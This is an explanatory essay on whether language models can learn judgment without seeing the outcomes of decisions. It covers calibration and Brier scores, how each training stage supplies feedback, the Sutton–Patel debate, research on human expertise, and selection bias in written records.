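# Can language models learn judgment without ever observing the consequences of their decisions?

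## What judgment is, and which consequences a language model does not see

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what people have written. Much of that writing records decisions, such as a court's ruling, a bank's approval of a loan, or an engineer's approval of a design. The writer usually gives reasons for the decision, but the outcome is often missing or recorded in another document that nobody has connected to the first. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on such text can acquire judgment or only learns to write like people who have it.

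A hospital discharge note records a decision but not its consequences. The doctor writes down why the patient came in, what the tests found, which drugs to continue, and the decision to send the patient home. If the patient returns nine days later, another doctor writes a separate note. The decision in the first note reads the same whether or not the patient returns. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, assembled 506,740 discharge notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. To label each note with whether the patient had returned, they had to search the records for an admission note within the following 30 days. In a live trial from January to April 2022, patients returned within 30 days after 3,271 of 29,286 discharges (11.17%).

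Doctors often don't learn the consequences of their decisions either. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022) report in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* that emergency clinicians have no systematic way to find out what happened to their patients. One physician they observed kept a list of patients in a pocket, and another wrote down a patient's phone number to follow up. *Exploring current physicians’ failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* describes the same problem when patients are transferred within a hospital, where the physician who made the early decisions may never hear how they worked out. This is a problem for a model that learns judgment by reading, because some of the recorded judgment comes from people who never had it checked.

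### Judgment, outcomes and consequences

Testing judgment requires a narrow definition. Here it means assigning probabilities and choosing actions well when the facts are incomplete and no rule settles the answer. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates these two skills in emergency triage, where two clinicians can agree on the chance that a patient needs emergency care but disagree about sending the patient in, because they weigh a missed emergency against a wasted visit differently.

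For a yes-or-no decision about whether to act, let *p* be the probability of the event that would make acting right, *a* the cost of acting needlessly, and *b* the cost of failing to act when the event comes. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *a* and not acting costs *p* × *b*. The two are equal when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), and above that threshold one should act. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a student who may drop out. If unneeded academic support costs 100 and an unprevented dropout costs 1,000, the college should step in at any probability above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The student's grades don't provide those two costs, and the college can't decide from the probability without them.

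A model can be good at forecasting and still be bad at acting on its forecasts, so a test of judgment has to measure both. When the same researchers asked six small models for a probability and an action in a single short answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's actions contradicted the probability it had just given.

An outcome is what happened after a decision or forecast, whatever caused it. A consequence is the difference the decision made, compared with what would have happened under another choice. A hospital readmission is an outcome, but it is much harder to tell whether it is a consequence of the discharge. Jiang and colleagues had six physicians review 100 readmissions that their model had correctly predicted, and the panel judged that 27 had been preventable at the time of discharge. Even that figure is a matter of opinion, since nobody saw the same patient both sent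 home and kept in the hospital. More records don't automatically settle the question. If a hospital keeps its sickest patients longest, long stays may go with more readmissions even if every extra day helps, which statisticians call confounding.

### Calibration and the Brier score

We can check probabilities against outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated, by the standard definition in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time in the long run, and likewise for every other probability. Because calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, one patient's return cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong.

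The Brier score marks each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. These marks are then averaged over all the questions, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Squaring the difference gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 100% gives 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest only when *p* = *q*. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference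 without squaring is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not lead forecasters to study the marking scheme instead of the weather. He worked at the US Weather Bureau. His version of the score runs from 0 to 2, double the present scale, so his figures are halved here. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts scored 0.095.

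The constant 30% is perfectly calibrated. It is also no help to anyone deciding which day to carry an umbrella. The hospital figures make the cost of this plainer. Saying 11.2% for every departing patient matches the overall rate of return and scores about 0.099. Now imagine a second forecaster who gives 40% to a fifth of the patients and 4% to the rest, and is right about both groups. The average is still 11.2% and the calibration is still perfect, but the score falls to about 0.079. Suppose that a needless extra day in hospital costs 1 and a return costs 10, which puts the threshold for keeping a patient at 1/11, or about 9%. With the constant forecast, the hospital keeps all of 1,000 patients and wastes 888 days. With the second forecast it keeps 200, wastes 120 days and sees 32 returns among the others, for a total cost of 440. (The sum takes for granted that the extra day prevents the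 return, and that is a claim about consequences.)

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking cases well but assigning them inaccurate probabilities. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, the leading models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency in 95 to 99% of pairs, yet most of the models were poorly calibrated.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a limited theoretical answer to whether a forecaster must see outcomes to be calibrated. A person whose probabilities obey the rules of probability should always expect to be calibrated if they learn every earlier result before making each new forecast. If they don't learn the results, and they regard the events as interchangeable, they should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent of one another. A doctor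 new to a hospital, for example, may not know whether its patients are sicker than average. Without seeing outcomes, the doctor bases every forecast on the same guess, and if the guess is wrong, all the forecasts are off in the same direction and nothing corrects them. A model that has never seen the outcomes of some class of decisions is in much the same position. But the theorem is about what a forecaster should expect, and a lucky or well-informed guess may still be right.

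### What feedback each stage of training gives

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage corrects the model against something different.

In pretraining, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training then adjusts it to give more probability to the piece the writer wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that piece, which is a proper scoring rule and pushes towards calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason. If a model puts too much total probability on the outputs it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the penalty. That is an easy improvement for training to make, so a model flexible enough to make it should end up with little bias of this kind. The paper reprints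 a 2023 OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

But this calibration is about what text comes next. On an exam question, the most likely answer in print is usually the true one, so calibration about text is nearly the same as calibration about the truth. At the end of a discharge note, the right prediction is "discharge home", whether or not the patient later came back to the hospital.

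In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers or actions and is adjusted towards those that earn more reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The feedback reflects raters' opinions at the time they read the answers. A rater who approves a hospital discharge plan has no more information than the model about whether the patient will return. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Even truthful comparisons can make a model's probabilities less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports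 experiments in which a standard formula turned a truthful judge's comparisons into scores. Training on this feedback moved 33 to 43 percentage points of an accurate model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation at hand. The harm to decisions was small once the researchers set aside physically impossible events.

The third kind of feedback comes from a program that runs tests on the model's code or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, note that developers mostly apply this method where results are deterministic and immediate. The results of real-world events are noisy and arrive late, but with some care a trainer can use the recorded result of an event in place of the test (forecasting fine-tuning). Pass-or-fail feedback also does not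 teach the model to express doubt. Kalai and colleagues show that when "I don't know" scores zero, the best policy is always to guess, however unsure the model is.

### Four meanings of "never observing the consequences"

With the stages laid out, the question in the title turns out to be at least four questions.

The text may omit the outcome, for example because the patient moved to another state and nobody recorded what happened. Or there may never have been an outcome: the triage cases above were invented, and the standard was what physicians thought each patient needed. Reading more text cannot supply the missing outcome, although the results of similar cases may allow a fair guess.

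Often, though, the outcome is recorded elsewhere in the text. In the NYU records, the readmission was a few notes away, and a search linked it to the earlier note. A company's optimistic plan and the report of its bankruptcy may both be in a model's training text, thousands of documents apart. Experiments can settle whether a model learns to connect decisions and outcomes like these from pretraining alone.

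Training data can include outcomes even if training never rewards the model according to them. A developer could append every readmission record to the matching discharge note and pretrain a model on the combined text. The model might learn a great deal about readmissions, but training would still correct it for how well it predicted words, and its reward would not depend on a forecast made before it saw the outcome.

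Finally, the model may never see what its own actions cause. A model rewarded for accurate election forecasts gets plenty of feedback from outcomes, but its forecasts don't change the elections, and it never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to teaching a model the effects of actions. Researchers make candidate changes to a software system and train a language model to predict which parts each change affects and the results of the checks run afterward. They can do this with software because they can run a change and observe its effects, but they can do much less of this in hospitals and governments.

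Most disputes on the subject confuse these meanings. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued to Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that a model already makes a prediction and is then corrected each time it predicts the next piece of text. Sutton answered that the next piece of text is the model's own action, and that the model never learns from the world's response to it. Both can be correct, since Patel has a point about pretraining, where every prediction is compared with the actual text, and Sutton is talking about the effects of a model's own actions. Neither settles whether written text contains enough outcomes to learn from.

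### Three views

Sutton argues that judgment comes from acting and finding out what follows, so a model trained on written text has at best an imitation of other people's judgment. A second view, close to one Patel put to him, is that text carries so much information about how things turn out that a model cannot predict it well without learning how the world works. A third view is that trainers can supply the missing outcomes themselves. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Future-as-Label*. They ask a model to forecast an event using only information from before it, then score the forecast against the result, which they already know.

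## The view that judgment must be learned from consequences

Sutton's case rests on what he means by intelligence and knowledge. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Knowledge is a set of expectations about what will happen, above all about what will happen if one does a certain thing. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he held language models to that standard. He was talking about intelligence in general. Put in terms of judgment, the argument runs roughly like this:

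1. To judge well is to know which action will bring about what one wants.
2. An expectation about the effects of an action is worth something only if the learner can compare it with what happens and correct it.
3. An action is right or wrong only in relation to a goal.
4. A language model learns from examples of what people said in a given situation. It has no goal in the world, and if a conversation takes an unlikely turn, the model does not change.
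5. Therefore a language model learns what people say about decisions, and has no way of finding out which decisions are right.

Patel suggested a compromise in which a model gets reasonable first guesses by imitating people, and trainers then let it learn from experience. Sutton rejected this because a first guess has to be a guess about some truth, and he said a system without a goal has no truth to guess at. This is probably the weakest part of his argument. A medical student who has read about sepsis but never treated it has untested beliefs, which become testable on the student's first day in the ward. If a trainer later gives a language model a goal, what the model learned from text can turn out right or wrong in much the same way.

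Sutton put the point more mildly in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview with him and the co-founder of his company, Oak Lab. He said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that they have conflicted in practice because researchers who build human knowledge into a system grow attached to it and neglect learning. He had made the same complaint in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that depend on what researchers know. But his complaint is about researchers' habits, and it could be true even if text contained plenty of good judgment.

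He also objects that language models stop learning once people start using them. He bases this objection on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that what the agent learns in advance is only a rough approximation, and it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it finds itself in. For example, a new employee has to learn what particular clients like, which nobody could have taught beforehand. This is a good objection, but it concerns keeping judgment up to date more than acquiring it. A doctor who stopped learning at fifty would slowly fall behind but would still have the judgment acquired by then.

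Consequences often arrive late, and Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent, in which the learner keeps a running prediction of the final result. A chess player, for example, wants to win the game but needs to learn from individual moves. Taking an opponent's piece raises the prediction, and the rise rewards the move immediately. Sutton thinks the founder of a company learns in the same way during the ten years before it pays off. But the prediction needs training too, and a founder may see only two or three companies through in a lifetime, whereas a chess program can play millions of games to the end.

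Sutton's own alternative is still a plan. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he described an architecture called OaK, in which an agent sets itself problems, learns ways to solve them, and learns what each way leads to. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said he could not show large-scale examples because researchers still lack a reliable way for neural networks to keep learning without forgetting what they knew. So the evidence for learning from consequences has to come from other systems and from people.

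### Rewards from raters and rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use this argument against training on human approval. They call a rater's approval prejudgment, because it comes before anyone has tried what the system proposes. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measuring the world after the system acts. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on the student's exam results.

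People can supply either kind of reward. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is giving grounded feedback. For a hospital discharge plan, grounded feedback might come from phoning the patient a month later.

Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgment usually puts a ceiling on performance, because a system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Later in the paper they omit the "usually" and write that such systems cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because people can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had. Kahneman and Klein (2009) mention in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could understand them once somebody explained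 them.

The ceiling is more of a problem when the merit of a choice shows only later. Sutton admires how AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, sacrifices pieces for an advantage that appears much later in the game. If a human had graded its moves one at a time, it might well have learned not to make those sacrifices.

Silver and Sutton write that grounded rewards measure the consequences of what an agent does. But these rewards measure outcomes, which may not depend on what the agent did. A student who passes an exam, for example, might have passed with a different tutor. An agent that teaches thousands of students can better estimate the effects of its lessons by trying different ones on similar students and comparing the results, which is an advantage of acting over reading.

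Someone must also decide which measurements count. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines signals according to the user's goal and changes when the user reports being dissatisfied. Human opinion therefore still sets the system's goal. That seems reasonable, since measurements alone could not determine how to weigh the two costs in the dropout example either.

### How far mathematics supports the view

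AI improved fastest in 2026 in areas where a computer can check an answer immediately, such as mathematics. Silver and Sutton had already pointed to an early example, AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

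These gains are good evidence that practice with reliable feedback takes a system further than imitation does, but they are weaker evidence about judgment. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics is different, because a proof works out what follows from assumptions, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. Judgment is needed where no rule settles the answer, but rules determine whether each line of a formal proof is valid. Sensing which approach will work does take some judgment, and a system that attempts millions of proofs gets quick feedback on that too. But this doesn't show that the system would do as well with a few hundred attempts whose results came months later and depended partly on luck.

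AlphaProof also began with human work and then learned from its own attempts, which is close to the compromise that Sutton rejected. Its developers supplied the checker that gave it feedback, so someone who thinks trainers can provide the missing outcomes could just as easily cite the result as support.

### Where people acquire judgment and where they don't

Psychologists have studied the same question in people. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying intuitive judgment, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire crew commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

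Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has been to many fires. Stock prices fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it.

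They draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared the professions in which experience brings skill with those in which it doesn't. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of the job but not at others. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

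Poor feedback probably explains several of the failures. Collins points out in *Expertise* that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices perform, and that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. This is a concern for training judgment from text, because court rulings, hiring reports and intelligence assessments record decisions at length, and a model that imitates them faithfully will imitate people who had little chance to learn from the results.

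The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind or wicked, depending on the feedback they give. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his examples of the meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained, and the emergency-room physician, who often never hears what happened to the patient.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases a person learns from with the cases in which the person later applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test never sees how the low scorers would have performed, and so cannot tell whether the test works. If the manager also gives the new recruits excellent mentors, they will do well because of the mentoring,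 and the manager will wrongly credit the test. Hiring more people in the same way won't correct either problem.

Their most alarming case is a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would fall ill, and he was always right because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands. He got plenty of feedback from his own actions, but all of it strengthened his false belief in his diagnostic skill. Sutton could fairly answer that a learner rewarded for healthy patients, and willing to leave some of them unexamined, would have discovered the mistake. But that learner needs more than experience, because it must also have the right goal and vary its actions.

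### Experts who saw the outcomes and still forecast badly

To test expert judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, between 1984 and 2003. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

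The experts were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. A forecaster with that record has an average Brier score of 0.25 on those events, the same as someone who always says 50%.

Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts had 12 years' experience on average. Those with more experience did no better than those with less, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view, that people learn judgment by experiencing how things turn out.

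Tetlock's finding has limits. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so they had learned something. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which makes random guessing look better than it is. Tetlock himself says in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that ignoring experts altogether is a dangerous misreading of his book.

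Kahneman and Klein argue that long-range political forecasting fails because history is too complex to forecast, and that no amount of experience could help. Their argument may be circular, because their evidence that history is unpredictable is that the experts failed to predict it. Tetlock's later work suggests that the forecasters were partly responsible. In a tournament with roughly 500 questions, held from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues found that simple training exercises improved people's Brier scores, and that the best forecasters stayed good over time and across different kinds of question. But a four-year tournament cannot test forecasts that take decades to resolve, and Kahneman and Klein may still be right about those.

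The experts in the first study also handled outcomes badly. Many remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had. Others said they had nearly been right. When a result surprised them, they revised their beliefs too little. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their estimate under the rules of probability, and Collins reports that the more eclectic thinkers made 59% of that change and those with one big theory only 19%. If a forecaster should have gone from 60% to 40%, an eclectic one would have stopped at about 48% and one with a big theory at about 56%.

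Kahneman had seen something similar in himself. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. He still felt sure about each new candidate. People learn little from an outcome unless they have a written forecast to compare it with and are willing to change their minds. A model in training may have an advantage over a person because the trainer has its forecast on record and the score determines the adjustment. A faulty memory of the forecast, or an excuse that it was almost right, cannot affect that adjustment.

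### Whether the learner must face the consequences itself

Judgment might require that someone received feedback, but not necessarily the learner. The evidence that someone must have received it is strong. Kahneman and Klein conclude that without a chance to learn the cues, a person's intuition can be accurate only by luck.

The evidence that the learner must act and face the results itself is much weaker. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Researchers asked them about particular cases to identify the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course for new nurses. The course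 gave beginners cues that others had learned at the bedside, though its wide adoption doesn't prove that it worked.

Hogarth and colleagues report experiments in which people watched a simulation produce one result after another, then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The participants had only observed unbiased outcomes and had changed nothing in the world. These findings are more relevant to assigning probabilities than to choosing actions.

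Sutton's own remarks also allow for learning from someone else's consequences. Patel described to him how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals. The process has too many steps for anyone to reason out, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed, though he called this a small addition to trial and error. He also said that one digital agent could learn about the world and others could start as copies of it, instead of each repeating the process. Such copies would have judgment before facing any consequences themselves.

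He could better reply that a copy receives everything the first agent learned, whereas a reader receives only what a writer managed to put into words. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew that a baby was ill, and it took trained interviewers to find out. Most experts are never interviewed this way, so much of what they learned from consequences may never be written down.

Acting also lets a learner choose what to try. The typhoid doctor's case notes would have misled a reader as thoroughly as his experience on the ward misled him, because they included no patients he had examined with clean hands. Someone had to try washing their hands to expose the mistake, but it could just as well have been a colleague who counted the outcomes and published the figures.

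## The view that written text already contains enough

Developers pretrain language models on documents of many kinds and dates. The same model has to predict memos that argue for a decision and the news reports, audits, court rulings, histories and obituaries written in later years. People who think text contains enough argue that a model can't predict the later documents well unless it learns what tends to follow from the kinds of decisions recorded in the earlier ones.

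### How a model could connect a decision to its outcome

In an invented example, a county board approves a landfill in 1998. The minutes record that the members chose a clay liner because it cost $2 million less than a plastic one, and that an engineer objected because the soil was sandy. In 2007 a newspaper reports, without mentioning the meeting, that families on a nearby road have stopped drinking from their wells.

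To connect the two documents, a model would have to work out that "the county site" in the article is the landfill in the minutes, and that a failed liner could explain the bad water and is a likelier cause than a leaking fuel tank at the local garage. To learn anything useful for the next landfill, it would also need some idea of how often clay liners hold in sandy soil.

Pretraining rewards this only indirectly, when it improves the model's prediction of the next piece of text. The model usually processes the two documents at different times, so it can only use what it has retained from the minutes. Suppose the article reaches the words "tests showed that the liner had". A model that has learned nothing about liners might give "leaked" a probability of 10%, and one that has learned about clay and sand might give it 40%. The training penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of that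 probability, falls from 2.30 to 0.92. If the article has 800 pieces with an average penalty of 2, this reduces the total penalty by less than 0.1%.

That is a weak training signal, but the same knowledge also helps the model predict inspection reports, lawsuits and engineering textbooks, so the effect adds up. A model will probably learn the general pattern about liners long before it learns the history of this landfill, and a future board needs the general pattern. Sometimes a person has already connected a decision to its outcome in writing, for example if a state auditor later quotes the 1998 minutes and blames the liner.

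### Patel's reply to Sutton

In October 2025, Patel returned to his disagreement with Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* and restated his earlier point about pretraining in Sutton's terms. He argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each attempt lasts for one piece of text and a better guess earns more reward.

The comparison works only with the right reward. If a model received a reward of 1 for matching the writer and 0 for missing, its best policy would be to produce the likeliest piece every time, and the reward would not train it to estimate how likely that piece was. The logarithmic penalty pushes it towards calibration. The comparison also does not resolve Sutton's objection about the effects of a model's own actions.

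Patel grants much of this. He agrees that a model learns what a person was likely to say, but he thinks it matters more whether this helps the model learn from real results afterwards. He points out that reinforcement learning has taken models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it could not have done without a reasonable starting point from human text. He also compares AlphaGo, which started from human games, with AlphaZero, which did not. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so starting from human games did not limit AlphaGo to human level.

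Patel thinks the choice between calling the result a model of the world and a model of people is mostly a question of words. He has a point, because people write partly in response to the world. Knowing what water does in sand helps a model predict what the engineer will say about a clay liner. But Patel's main claim is only that text gives a model a good start, which supports supplying outcomes during training at least as well as it supports relying on text alone. He also concedes several of Sutton's complaints, including that language models don't keep learning in use and need far more data than people do.

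### Calibration after pretraining

If text contains enough to learn judgment from, a model's confidence should roughly match its accuracy after pretraining. On factual multiple-choice questions it usually does, as the chart mentioned earlier from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows for GPT-4.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this to questions that a model answers in its own words in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model was 70% confident. Across more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, and small models did about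 as well as large ones.

Their explanation resembles that of Kalai and colleagues but adds a theorem. It states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no simple adjustment to its confidence would reduce its average penalty. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average penalty is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut that to 0.673. They also add the condition that the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They have only partial proofs that pretraining will then find such improvements, but the experiments are consistent with this.

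When pretrained models worked through mathematics problems step by step, they could not tell in advance what answer they would reach, and their calibration broke down. The most common answer was almost always right but came up in too small a share of the attempts, so the models were underconfident. Many hard decisions also need working through, so a model that is well calibrated about capital cities may not be well calibrated about those decisions.

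Later training often damages calibration too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. In the usual chat format, the later versions answered 73% of exam questions correctly, up from 68% before the training. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 22 percentage points, and the Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232.

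How well a model stays calibrated seems to depend on the kind of later training it gets. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained on preferences between answers became badly overconfident. Some of the lost calibration may be recoverable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improved the model's calibration without retraining.

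Current models differ widely in how they behave when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, had a rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

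A model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy figure. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B scored 8%. The differences probably come more from how developers trained the models after pretraining than from what the models had read. Guessing is an action, and a model may guess even when it assigns its answer only a 20% chance of being right, so a high rate doesn't prove that its probabilities are bad.

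Somebody had already written down the answers to all these questions, including the medical licensing questions in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). On those, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its average confidence was 96%, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. A doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient often has neither the relevant facts nor a correct option to pick from, both of which an exam question provides.

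### What people write down and what they leave out

The main weakness of learning from text is that people don't write about a fair sample of decisions. Suppose 1,000 founders mortgage their homes to start companies, and 100 succeed. Half of the successful founders tell the story in a memoir or a magazine profile, but only 2% of the others do. That produces 50 stories of success and 18 of failure. A model calibrated to these stories would give such a founder a 74% chance of success, when the real figure is 10%. Forecasting 74% for all 1,000 founders gives a Brier score of about 0.50 (lower is better), while forecasting 10% gives 0.09.

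Other kinds of writing overrepresent failures, as when newspapers report landfills that leak and ignore the ones that don't. Training on more memoirs or newspapers would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong figure, much as hiring more people in the same way doesn't help Hogarth's manager.

The best reply is that other documents, such as bankruptcy registers and business surveys, include founders who never told their stories, so a model that has learned from both kinds of source could correct the bias. In this example, successful founders are 25 times as likely to tell their story. Dividing the odds of 50 to 18 by 25 gives 2 to 18, which is the true 10%. But pretraining doesn't require the model to make this correction, because 74% is still the best prediction for the next memoir. The model may answer 74% or 10% depending on whether the question sounds more like a magazine profile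 or a statistical report.

Writers also know the outcome of the events they describe. A history may call a merger "ill-fated" in its first sentence, and a model can then predict the failure from that word without learning anything about mergers. Less obviously, hindsight affects which details writers include. A historian mentions the finance director's warning because the company collapsed. Finance directors at thriving companies gave warnings too, but nobody had a reason to write about them, so warnings look far more predictive than they were. Memoirs may be even more distorted by hindsight, given how badly Tetlock's experts remembered their own forecasts.

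The reply is fairly strong here, because much text was written before the outcome was known. Board minutes, letters, parliamentary debates and the newspapers of the day record what people thought at the time. A model can often tell such documents from later accounts by their dates and style. It still has to connect them to the outcomes, but at least the writers could not have chosen the details to fit what happened later.

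Some decisions are never written down, such as when a nurse decides not to wake the doctor or a foreman lets a crew keep working in light rain. A model can sometimes learn the lesson without the cases behind it. If a handbook says to stop work on a roof once it is wet, the model can learn that rule without seeing any of the accidents that prompted it. Training on many writers may also average out some of their individual errors, but it cannot recover cases that none of them recorded. The claim that text contains enough therefore seems hard to defend for everyday judgment of this kind.

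### Learning to experiment by reading

Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data cannot reason about actions, however complete the data, because patterns in the data don't reveal what would happen if someone intervened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far this limit applies to a system that learns from records of other people's experiments.

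In their simplest test, an agent faced five variables, A to E, which affected one another differently in each round. It could first set each variable once and see how the others changed. It then had to make a given variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the agent only to copy the recorded actions of an expert that did this almost perfectly. In every training record, D had no effect on E. They then tested the agent in rounds where D, directly or through other variables, was the strongest influence on E.

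The agent discovered the new link through its own experiments, used it, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where only five mattered in any given round, it also learned to experiment on the relevant five, including combinations it had never seen an expert test.

But the agent still had to be able to act after training. Observation alone was not enough during the test, because the agent had learned how to find out what causes what and still had to apply that method. A language model advising on a hospital discharge usually can't send the patient home to see what happens.

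In a harder test, the agent had to discover whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. It learned much more readily when it also had to predict short written explanations of each result. In one set of records, the rewarded object was unusual in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could not tell from the records alone which feature counted. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same was true for colour and texture.

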